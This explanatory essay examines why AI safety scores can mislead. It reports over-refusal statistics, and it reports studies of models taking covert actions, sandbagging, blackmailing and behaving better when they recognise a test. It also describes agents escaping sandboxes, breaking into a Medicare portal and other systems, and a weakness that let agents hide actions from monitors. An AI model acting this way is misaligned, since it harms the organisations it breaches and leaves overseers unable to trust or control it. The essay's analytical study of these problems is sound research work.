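Some models avoid causing harm only because they aren't good enough at it. AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks, scores how much of each task an agent completes. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that a failed attempt therefore counts as safe. They compared 18 models from 2024 and 2025, and the small Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score. It also had the second-lowest scores on tests of scientific knowledge and of resistance to prompt injection. Incompetence can't be the whole explanation, though, because Mistral-Nemo scored even lower on the science test and had one of the worst AgentHarm scores.

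A score based on completed harmful tasks can hide an increase in refusals. Suppose a model attempts 30% of harmful tasks and completes 40% of those, or 12% of the total. Its successor attempts only 20% but completes 90% of those, or 18% of the total. The successor refuses more often but still does more harm, because it completes more of the tasks it attempts. Testers can show both changes by reporting attempts and completions separately. AgentHarm's software records refusals, but the main score doesn't include them.

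*CyberDualEval* (2026), a test that uses cybersecurity requests, includes a threat score, which is the share of risky requests that the model fulfils. The score falls when the model refuses, but also when it runs out of budget before finishing. A separate measure covers only whether the model complied with the right requests.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

Greater capability can also raise a safety score. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) investigates how often this happens. The title means presenting capability improvements as safety progress.

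They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of ability, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine. They rescaled each test so that its scores had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ is a model's rescaled score on the first test and w₁ is that test's weight. The capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' test scores. Finally, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer.

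| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising what is morally acceptable | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating popular misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting the attacks | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
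| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the average correlation between two capability tests was about 0.68. By that standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA closely resembled capability tests. Around half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated highly with capability.

The Brier score is a good example of how this can happen. Researchers use it to measure calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. For yes/no questions it has two parts:

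Brier score = average of (P − c)² + average of P(1 − P)

where c is the model's stated confidence and P is the share of answers at that confidence that are right. Lower scores are better. A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time has perfect calibration, but its score is 0.24. A model that is 95% confident and right 90% of the time is overconfident, yet it gets a better score of 0.0925, because the second part of the formula rewards accuracy. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. A measure based on only the first part had a correlation of 0.20.

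A gain that comes from capability may still be real. If a more capable model repeats fewer misconceptions, it misleads fewer people, whatever caused the improvement. In the published version of the study, Ren and colleagues call a strong correlation "a good outcome" when the benchmark measures something meaningful, since larger models may then largely solve the problem. But a developer can't judge the effect of its safety work from a gain that would have happened anyway. It could stop that work and still report higher TruthfulQA scores for a while.

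The correlations also can't show that capability caused the higher scores. Developers with the most computing power may also spend the most on safety training. Training does seem to matter. On a test of refusing to help with cyberattacks, the published version reports a correlation between capability and score of −0.25 among base models, which have not learned to follow instructions, and 0.55 among chat models. A reader commenting on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the team's summary, added that a correlation doesn't measure the size of the effect. Scores can follow capability closely even if the most capable model beats the least capable by only one point, which is too small a gain to advertise as a breakthrough.

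Later studies found weaker and less stable correlations between capability and safety. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily agents take harmful actions, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular rating of general ability. Wang and colleagues tested 21 models in fictional scenarios that gave them a reason to blackmail someone or leak information. More capable models tended to behave worse, but the correlation weakened from −0.44 to −0.16 in a larger set of 40 models. The correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks rose from 0.08 to 0.34 in the larger set. Both changes could be due to chance. Among models from the same developer, the correlations were sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and models of similar capability from different developers often differed in safety.

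These studies measured behaviour under pressure or attack, whereas the highest correlations in the 2024 study came mostly from tests of knowledge and answer quality. They therefore narrow its findings more than they contradict them. The number of models also matters. Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks with seven models, a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 with 18 models.

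A developer can separate the effect of safety training from that of capability by testing the same base model with and without the new training. Outsiders can only estimate how much safety improvement to expect from capability alone. Suppose that among earlier models, each ten-point rise in capability went with a three-point rise in a safety score. If a new model is 20 points more capable and scores six points higher on safety, its safety gain matches the trend. A 15-point safety gain would suggest that something besides capability had improved. This assumes that the old trend still holds, which the results of Wang and colleagues give some reason to doubt.

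### Refusing more, or refusing less

Developers can also change a safety score by making a model more or less cautious. With a poorly chosen metric, indiscriminate caution can even beat genuine judgement. R-Judge asks models to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe, and 52.7% of the records are unsafe. Its main metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are right. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time, so its score is

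F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

Wang and colleagues found that this beats five of 21 real models, all of which can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The program's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on safe and unsafe records, is 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

Refusal tests need the same kind of balance. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 500 harmful prompts, covering weapons of mass destruction, political violence and crime, with a harmless one on a similar topic. Experts wrote four to seven yes/no questions for each harmful prompt, such as whether the response names specific chemicals for making explosives. Three judge models answer each question, and the majority answer is used. A safer model has a lower *risk score*, the average percentage of "yes" answers, and a better-balanced one also has a lower *over-refusal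 score*, the percentage of harmless prompts it refuses.

The table shows some results from Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard. The last column adapts a formula from *CyberDualEval* that adds the rate of correct compliance to the rate of correct refusal and subtracts 1. A model scores 0 if it refuses everything or refuses nothing. The combined figures are approximate because the FORTRESS risk score measures how harmful the responses are and isn't strictly a rate of failed refusals.

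| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07 | 0.66 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38.01 | 4.45 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.37 | 5.04 | 0.71 |
| o3 | 16.01 | 7.42 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave more harmful answers than 3.5 Sonnet but made about 80% fewer needless refusals. A test with only harmful prompts would miss the drop in refusals and show that Claude had become much less safe. Some of the earlier model's safety had come from general caution, and users lost that protection when Anthropic corrected the over-refusal.

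The next step, from 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4, is easier to interpret. The risk score fell by almost 14 points while the over-refusal score hardly changed. Greater caution would normally have raised the number of both correct and needless refusals, so Sonnet 4 was probably better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Whether Sonnet 4 was an improvement on 3.5 Sonnet depends on how bad each kind of error is. Its risk score is 11.4 points higher and its over-refusal score 16.0 points lower. Sonnet 4 has the better combined score because that score treats the two errors as equally bad. If one point of risk matters more than about 1.4 points of over-refusal, 3.5 Sonnet is better. Many people would weight risk that heavily for requests about biological weapons, but they might not for ordinary questions about crime.

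Scale AI gives Claude Opus 4.6, without extended thinking, a risk score of 20.52, compared with 27.61 for Opus 4. The risk scores alone can't show whether the newer model had better judgement or was just more cautious, so the over-refusal scores are needed too. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a follow-up that includes models such as GPT-5.2, keeps the over-refusal score and gives more weight to the most severe kinds of harm.

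The usefulness of paired prompts depends on the harmless ones. In one FORTRESS pair, the harmful prompt asks how the robbers in a famous 1950 Boston heist could have got away with it using modern technology, and the harmless one asks what happened. A model could answer the history question and still refuse many legitimate questions about security systems. *RefusalBench* (2026) therefore includes a middle category. It has 47 sets of three prompts about protein design. Each set keeps the task the same and changes only the biological target, from benign to borderline to dual-use (useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes). If a model refuses one prompt in a set and answers another, the difference is probably due to the target rather than the wording.

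### Different prompts, attacks and judges

Developers have good reasons to change their tests, but the new results can't be compared directly with earlier ones. According to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card of August 2025, the company's standard test of disallowed content had become nearly saturated, so OpenAI added a harder one based on real conversations. Someone who compared an older model's result on the old test with GPT-5's result on the new one would underestimate the improvement. OpenAI also ran older models on the new test, which made a fair comparison possible.

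Even removing prompts can change a score. Suppose a model fails 8 of 400 prompts, or 2%. If the developer drops 300 prompts that every model passes, as OpenAI did with the easy part of StrongReject, the same eight failures are 8% of the remaining 100.

Stronger attacks can cancel a gain completely. For example, a new model may be twice as hard to break as the old one, but testers may also have found an attack that works twice as often.

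| | Success rate of the old attack | Success rate of the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 40% |
| New model | 10% | 20% |

If the developer tests each model only with the best attack available at the time, it publishes 20% for both. The other two cells show the gain. But attackers can use the new attack too, so in practice the new model is about as easy to break as the old one was when it came out. A flat attack success rate can therefore mean that safety work has kept pace with attackers, even if people are no better protected than before.

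Even a full table leaves some doubt, because attacks often work best on the model they were made for, as Mitra's tests of Gemma suggest. The old attack in the example may therefore make the new model look safer than it is, and an attack developed on the new model may do the same for the old one. The comparison is fairer if the attacker has the same time and tools to search for weaknesses in each model.

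Adding prompts to FORTRESS changed its scores. The original results used 500 public harmful prompts, and the leaderboard adds a private set, for more than 1,010 in total. On the larger set, the risk score was 1.1 points lower for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.1 points lower for GPT-4o and 3.7 points lower for DeepSeek R1, probably because the private prompts are slightly easier. A developer that compared its new model's leaderboard score with an old model's score from the original study could claim a few points of progress even if the new model were no safer.

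A change of judge can also hide progress or make it appear where there is none. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small open models on ordinary tasks and measured the effect on their safety. They used 1,840 harmful prompts from several benchmarks and compared two judges, one that scores harmful content and one that scores compliance with the request. Their conclusions about the effect of fine-tuning changed with the benchmark and the judge.

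Heavy training on multiple-choice questions led some of the models to answer harmful prompts with a single letter. The judge for harmful content marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe, so a loss of ability looked like a loss of safety. Frontier models rarely break down like this, and the error in a typical system card is probably much smaller. But the study shows that a judge can become less reliable when a new model answers in an unfamiliar style.

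A change of judge is the easiest to correct for. If the developer has kept the old model's answers, it can have the new judge label them without running the model again. Correcting for a change in prompts or attacks requires running the old model again, and the developer may have withdrawn it by then.

### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, its score depends on how often it does so:

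measured failure rate = r × f₁ + (1 − r) × f₂

Here r is the share of test cases that the model recognises as tests, f₁ is its failure rate in those cases and f₂ is its failure rate in the others. Suppose f₁ is 0.1% and f₂ is 4%. If the model recognises 20% of test cases, the measured rate is 3.22%. If the next model recognises 80% and otherwise behaves identically, the measured rate is 0.88%. The failure rate appears to have fallen by almost three-quarters, but in real use it is still 4% if the model never mistakes a user's request for a test.

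Developers therefore need to know whether recognition causes better behaviour. The most direct evidence comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues studied scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. As a measurable substitute, they counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test.

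The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about written rules against covert action and deception before acting. They tested the models on 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, chosen to differ from the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. To find out whether this affected their behaviour, the researchers edited the reasoning to strengthen or weaken that belief and let the models continue. The models took covert actions less often when they believed they were being tested and more often when they did not. The researchers concluded that recognising the tests might explain part of the fall in covert actions.

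Suppose the training only made o3 recognise more tests, and that o3 never acts covertly when it recognises one. By the formula, the share of tests it fails to recognise would have to shrink by 97% for the rate of covert action to fall from 13% to 0.4%. So even if o3 had recognised no tests before the training, it would have to recognise at least 97% of them afterwards. That is possible in artificial scenarios, but it seems more likely that the training also improved o3's conduct.

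Another 2025 study, *Agentic Misalignment* by Lynch, Wright and colleagues, gave Claude Opus 4 a motive for blackmail and compared what it did with what it said about its situation. The model blackmailed someone in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was a test. This is weaker evidence that recizing a test changes behavior, because the model's decision could have influenced what it wrote about the situation. But the gap is large enough that a modest change in how often the model recognizes tests could shift the overall blackmail rate by many percentage points.

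Discarding every run in which the model mentions a test avoids this problem only if the model mentions every test it recognises. Suppose the earlier model, which fails in 0.1% of recognised cases and 4% of the others, mentions only half of the tests it recognises. As the share of cases it recognises rises from 20% to 80%, the failure rate in the remaining runs falls from 3.57% to 1.40%, even though the model has become no safer.

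Models have continued to recognise tests in 2026. In early testing of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, Apollo Research saw the model explicitly recognise tests so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. GPT-6.2 Astra's flat alignment scores are also hard to interpret, partly because readers do not know how much recognition changed on each test or how much it affected behaviour.

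Recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour. A model that follows an instruction hidden in a web page may not have noticed that the instruction came from an attacker, and knowing about the test wouldn't necessarily help. Suppose a model fails 3% of the time when it recognises a test and 4% when it doesn't. A rise in recognition from 20% to 80% would then lower the measured failure rate only from 3.8% to 3.2%. Recognition could also make a score worse, if the model decides that an action is acceptable because nobody will be hurt. Evidence that a model recognises tests more often is a reason to check its score, but doesn't prove that the score overstates its safety.

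To check whether a model behaves better because it recognizes a test, researchers can suppress that recognition and repeat the test. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes patterns in the model's internal activity that were associated with artificial or suspicious scenarios. When researchers suppressed some of these patterns, the model misbehaved moderately more often. This method can detect recognition that the model never mentions, but only if researchers have found the right patterns, and suppressing them may disturb other parts of the model's reasoning.

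Testers can also make scenarios more realistic, for example by building them from real traffic. If the failure rate rises as scenarios become harder to tell from real use, the original estimate was probably too low. But realistic scenarios may also be more difficult, so testers need to keep the task the same and change only the clues that reveal the test.

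## Safety work whose effects appear late

An accurate safety score can still be a poor guide to how safety work is going. The score measures the model on the day of the test, but the work that shaped the model may have ended months earlier, and current work may not affect any model until next year. If a team makes progress in spring but the developer doesn't release its next model until winter, scores will stay flat through summer and autumn.

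### Where the delays come from

Some safety work takes effect only in a new training run. In pretraining, usually the largest stage, a model learns from a huge collection of data. Removing dangerous material from that data can make the model less useful for building a biological weapon, but only if it is done before training starts. In October 2026 AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reported that this kind of filtering was effective and selective in open-weight protein models, though not necessarily durable if someone trains the model further. A developer that adopted the method that month would see no benefit in its existing models. Delays to the next training run also delay the benefit. Profile.ru's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's largest planned training run was on hold, which would have delayed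 the effect of any new data or tasks meant for that run.

A safeguard can also be ready long before there is much for it to prevent. On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Suppose an older model attempts such an attack in 0.1% of runs, a newer one does so in 10%, and a safeguard blocks 90% of attempts. In 1,000 runs of each model, the safeguard would stop about one attack by the older model and 90 by the newer one. A developer that tested the safeguard only on the older model could hardly detect its effect.

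Finished work can take months to reach users. In 2026, this happened with a fix for Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool with a flaw that could let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's source code had contained the fix since February, before anyone knew the flaw was a security problem, but no new version came out at the time. Updated versions followed after OpenAI found the flaw in the autumn while testing its own defences. Most users therefore went without a finished fix for more than six months. A new training method for AI models faces similar delays, because the developer has to try it on a large model and check for side effects before the next training run can include it.

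Safety research can also start late. Researchers outside the large companies often need open-weight models, because they can't retrain a closed model or examine its internal workings. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If a safety problem appears only at a certain level of cyber ability, outside researchers may have to wait about as long as this gap before they can study it properly. Many problems can be studied without the strongest models, though. For example, the training methods that Anthropic's automated researchers found on small models also worked on models several times larger.

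Finally, a failure in use can go unnoticed or unreported for months. An OpenAI model broke into an Australian government website in June 2026. OpenAI had recorded the break-in by August and notified the agency in September.

### Three quarters of work in one release

Suppose a model fails on 4% of prompts, and each quarter's safety work would cut the failure rate by 20%. The developer ships the changes from three consecutive quarters together.

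| Quarter | Failure rate if each quarter's work shipped at once | Failure rate of the released model | Measured change from the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4% | 4% | |
| 1 | 3.2% | 4% | None |
| 2 | 2.56% | 4% | None |
| 3 | 2.05% | 2.05% | 49% fewer failures |

If a team ships several safety changes together, quarterly comparisons could show no progress for half a year and then a large improvement, even though the team worked equally well throughout. Shipping the changes together makes their combined effect easier to detect. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, detecting a fall in the failure rate from 4% to 3.2% takes about 8,500 prompts per model, while detecting a fall from 4% to 2.05% takes about 1,200. But it's harder to tell which changes caused the fall.

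A *lagged model* relates a change in the score to work done in earlier periods. A simple version is

ln(new rate / old rate) = −(b₁w₁ + b₂w₂ + b₃w₃)

where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the amounts of safety work in the three quarters before the release, and each b is the effect of a unit of that quarter's work. If every w is 1, the three effects must add up to 0.67. They could be equal, at 0.22 each, which is the true answer of 20% per quarter. But the equation would also hold if the first two quarters' work achieved nothing and the third cut failures by 49%, or if the first quarter's changes raised failures by 10% and each of the others cut them by 32%.

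One release gives one equation with three unknowns, so separating the effects would take at least three releases with different mixtures of work, and more to average out random variation. A developer that releases a major model twice a year would need well over a year to collect that many, and by then its models and training methods would have changed.

A before-and-after comparison does not require estimating the lags. The tester runs the old and new models on the same prompts with the same judge and measures the effect of all the changes together. Part of that effect may come from general improvement, which the tester can estimate from a kind of failure that the changes were not meant to fix. Suppose that kind fell from 5% to 4%, a cut of 20%. General improvement alone would have lowered the targeted rate from 4% to 3.2%, and the changes would account for the further fall to 2.05%, a cut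 of 36%. This assumes that general improvement reduces both kinds of failure by the same proportion.

Only the developer can go further, by training extra versions of the model that each leave out one change. Three changes require three extra training runs. Developers can afford this for small models but rarely for the largest, and a change may affect small and large models differently.

### From the event to the disclosure

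The Australian case has unusually precise dates. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) describes an experimental model, meant only for internal use, that was researching government spending on medicines for skin conditions. OpenAI intended it to use published statistics, but it found a way into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, where it ran commands and retrieved internal files.

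Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline from documents tabled in parliament. The break-in happened early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, and the agency's staff read the message the next day. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Australia announced it on 24 September, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the breach and another 29 to report it, and Australia took another 14 to tell the public, 97 days after the break-in.

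The delays were very different in two other OpenAI incidents. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, a research model got around internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot.

| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When OpenAI noticed | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Agency emailed on 10 September, public told on 24 September |
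| Hugging Face | July | About a week later, according to unnamed sources | Hugging Face announced the attack in July, and OpenAI acknowledged its role days later |
| Outside chatbot | 20 September | Within 15 minutes | OpenAI described it in a report updated on 25 September |

The dates for Hugging Face come from iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* and Profile.ru, and those for the chatbot come from Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare* reports that Google's Gemini also entered the systems of three real companies during a test in May, and that Google was at least the fourth large developer to admit such an incident that year.

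Delays like these make recent months look safer than they were. Suppose 20 incidents happen every month, and it takes four months for all of them to become known. At the end of September, the record might list 20 incidents for May, 14 for June, 8 for July, 2 for August and none for September. A chart of these figures would suggest rapid progress, even though the actual number of incidents stayed at 20 a month.

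An analyst can correct for this by comparing counts taken the same length of time after each month ends. In the example, the count of June incidents known by the end of August and the count of July incidents known by the end of September are both 8.

The recorded severity of an incident can also change. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. But IT-Online's summary of OpenAI's later statement, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. A severity rating based on the email alone would have been too low.

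### More incidents on record, fewer in fact

Comparing months at the same age works only if the speed and thoroughness of detection stay the same. The number of recorded incidents is

recorded incidents = actual incidents × share detected

If 200 incidents happen in a year and the developer detects 10% of them, it records 20. If better safeguards halve the number of incidents to 100 the next year and better monitoring raises the detection rate to 60%, the developer records 60, three times as many as before.

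Something like this may have happened at OpenAI, though nobody can tell from the published counts. After the Hugging Face attack, the company began to search its earlier training and evaluation runs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the search goes back to November 2025. By 23 October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That total depends on how far back and how thoroughly OpenAI searched, so it doesn't show whether agents misbehaved more or less often after July.

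More sensitive monitoring also finds milder cases. OpenAI's review identified activity at four Australian public bodies. At Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the model ran commands on the server. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents failed to get past access controls, and the material they downloaded appears to have been public. A simple count of incidents weights both cases equally, so it can rise even as the typical incident becomes less serious.

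The best correction is to run the new monitor on old logs. The same monitor then covers every month, and the developer can divide the number of incidents found each month by the number of agent runs that month. This can still miss actions that agents hid. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

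### The pauses of August and September 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped training its most powerful models for two weeks in August. Profile.ru reports that the company isolated its research environments more tightly from the internet and monitored its most capable models more closely. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring needed about 20% as much computing power as the models. Smaller training runs continued, partly to test the new protections.

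The chatbot incident on 20 September led to another pause, which lasted 11 days. According to Exame, the model exploited weak filtering in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes after it arrived, but an expected automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the access.

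OpenAI also set teams of AI agents to work on escaping from its research environments. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that the agents found ways to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October.

OpenAI tightened its isolation in August, but the September incident showed that at least one route out remained. Monitoring caught that incident within minutes, whereas the Medicare break-in took weeks to detect. The August changes may explain the faster detection, but two incidents of different kinds aren't enough to establish that.

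Results for OpenAI's models show no clear improvement. In late September, the company held back a version of Astra that had failed its safety evaluations, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website* reported. The later GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But the September changes affected OpenAI's research environments, which are separate from those its customers use. Better isolation could prevent future break-ins from those research environments without changing how models answer safety benchmarks.

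Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The failure rate in Anthropic's sandbox test later fell to 3.1% with Claude Mythos 5.2, which was released after the pause. If that release had cut the failure rate by the same proportion as the previous release, it would have been about 11%.

The difference between 11% and 3.1% might be due to the pause, training changes that Anthropic had already planned, greater general ability, or a better ability to recognise the test. A single earlier step is also too little evidence to estimate what would have happened without the pause.

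A drop in serious incidents after a pause may be due to chance, because companies tend to pause after an unusually bad month. If the number of incidents varies at random, the months after a very bad one will usually have fewer, whatever the company does.

OpenAI's escape exercise could provide stronger evidence if the company gave the same agents the same time and hints in the old and repaired environments, then compared how often they got out. Exame notes that researchers supplied code and clues, so the escape rate would not match the rate in ordinary training. But the difference between the two rates would measure the effect of the repairs, and OpenAI would not have to wait for a new model.

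### Safety knowledge as a stock

Some safety research may help mainly by making future models safer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) treats safety knowledge as a stock that grows with research and protects every later model. He models an 18-month period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model, a catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and the *hazard* is the chance that it happens in a given month if it hasn't happened already.

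A companion paper, Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), writes the hazard as

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S)

where F is the capability of the best model, h is the danger of having such a model in use, k is the danger of each further gain in capability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. In the scenario, a company that puts 5% of its computing power into safety research adds about 0.086 to S each month. A year adds 1.03, which multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36. Extra computing power has diminishing returns, so quadrupling the safety share makes knowledge grow only 1.5 times as fast.

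In the scenario, three-quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months. Safety research in the first month lowers all later hazard by about 8%, but most of the benefit comes more than a year later. A company that judged the research by what went wrong over the following year would miss most of its value.

In these models, safety knowledge reduces the hazard as soon as it exists, without waiting for a training run or a product. If it instead took three months to take effect and everything else stayed the same, the hazard after the first three months would be about 30% higher than in the original scenario, and the probability of catastrophe over the whole period would rise from 75% to about 83%.

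How much safety research lowers the hazard, called its productivity, is unknown. Gan obtained the figure of 0.086 by fitting the model to judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than to measurements of safety research. The group's worked example has a 75% risk of catastrophe at full speed and about 40% under strict regulation. Gan describes the numbers as a scenario rather than estimates.

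The unknown productivity of safety research matters for policy. Suppose a regulator wants to cap the monthly hazard and limit the delay in development to 12 months, for a total development time of at most 30 months. In Gan's scenario, safety research must first halve the hazard about 5.8 times. With all computing power devoted to safety, that takes at least 17.2 months at the fitted productivity. At half that productivity, it would take more than 34 months, and the regulator could not meet both limits.

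The timing of safety research also matters. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers moving computing power from customers to safety, weighted toward the early months. In one version, this lowers a 75% probability of catastrophe to 51%, and a 25% probability to 14%. Early research can reduce more of the hazard because more of it is still ahead, but later research may be more productive because stronger models can help with it.

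The case for early work also depends on how well knowledge carries over to later models. A method that works on today's models may fail on a different design, and Gan finds that guaranteeing both the cap and the deadline becomes harder if knowledge loses value over time.

In the same scenario, an 11-day pause with safety research continuing at its usual rate would add about 0.03 to the stock and lower the later hazard by about 3%. If a model's failure rate on a benchmark fell in the same proportion, from 4% to 3.88%, detecting the change would take about 400,000 prompts per model.

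## Measuring the effort needed to break a safeguard

A model's pass rate can't exceed 100%, but the effort an attacker may need to get a forbidden answer has no upper limit. Suppose one attempt in 500 succeeds against an old model and one in 5,000 against its successor. The pass rates are 99.8% and 99.98%, too close for a 400-prompt benchmark to distinguish, but the attacker needs ten times as many attempts on average against the newer model.

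If every attempt has the same chance of success, p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 0.2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 3% over 15 attempts and 86% over 1,000. Against the successor, the chance over 1,000 attempts is only 18%.

Counting attempts instead of failures only changes the scale of the measurement. A tester who sends random prompts until one succeeds learns no more per prompt than one who runs a benchmark. Measuring effort helps mainly because a skilled attacker looks for weak points, and may find in an afternoon what random prompts would take months to reveal.

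The formula is also a poor guide to real attacks, because attempts affect one another and targets differ. In the prompt-injection tests of Claude Opus 4.6, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. From that rate, the formula predicts a success rate of 79% by the eighth attempt and almost 100% by the 200th, but the actual rate after 200 attempts was only 78.6%. The model probably resisted in some scenarios however many times the attacker tried. Attackers can also do better than the formula predicts if they learn from near misses, or do worse than it predicts if the developer closes their account. Testers therefore have to run the full series of attempts instead of extrapolating from single ones.

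### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures effort in hours of expert time. Its red-teamers, who act as attackers, look for a *universal jailbreak*, one reusable attack that defeats a model's safeguards across most harmful requests in a domain. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert broke the earlier model's safeguards against biological misuse in about 10 minutes with a publicly known attack. Breaking the later model's safeguards took over seven hours and required a new attack. The two attacks worked about equally well.

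The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* called this a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations", but two models are little evidence of a trend. AISI doesn't name them, and if they came from different developers, part of the rise may reflect differences between companies. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's testing, said recent models from different providers could take from 30 minutes to five hours to break.

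Chance also affects the measured increase. If AISI made one search per model, and search times vary as much as they would with independent attempts, the 95% interval for the increase runs from just over onefold to about 1,600-fold. Expert search times probably vary less than that, but one time per model can't establish the size of the increase.

The two times also measure somewhat different things. An expert took ten minutes to find and apply an existing attack, while it took seven hours to invent a new one. If someone published the new attack and the developer didn't fix the weakness, the next tester might need only ten minutes again.

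Results for biological misuse are a poor guide to other domains. Davies described a model that took about five hours to break on biological requests and about ten minutes on other harmful ones. According to the talk's summary, open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. AISI notes that progress can look rapid or very muted depending on which systems and kinds of misuse testers measure.

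Capability explains little of the difference in how well models resist attacks. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, the science test, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and found that the scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes most of the progress to the effort companies put into their defences. If that is right, time to a jailbreak is less likely than many safety benchmarks to rise just because models become more capable. However, the competition measured success rates, not time.

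AISI's hours also don't measure how long an outsider would need. When AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI gave it prototypes, access to the written reasoning of the safety monitors, and the option to switch off some protections. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer to develop an attack like the one that took its expert seven hours. Even so, its testers have found a universal jailbreak for every system they have tried, so the higher figure shows only that the later model took longer to break.

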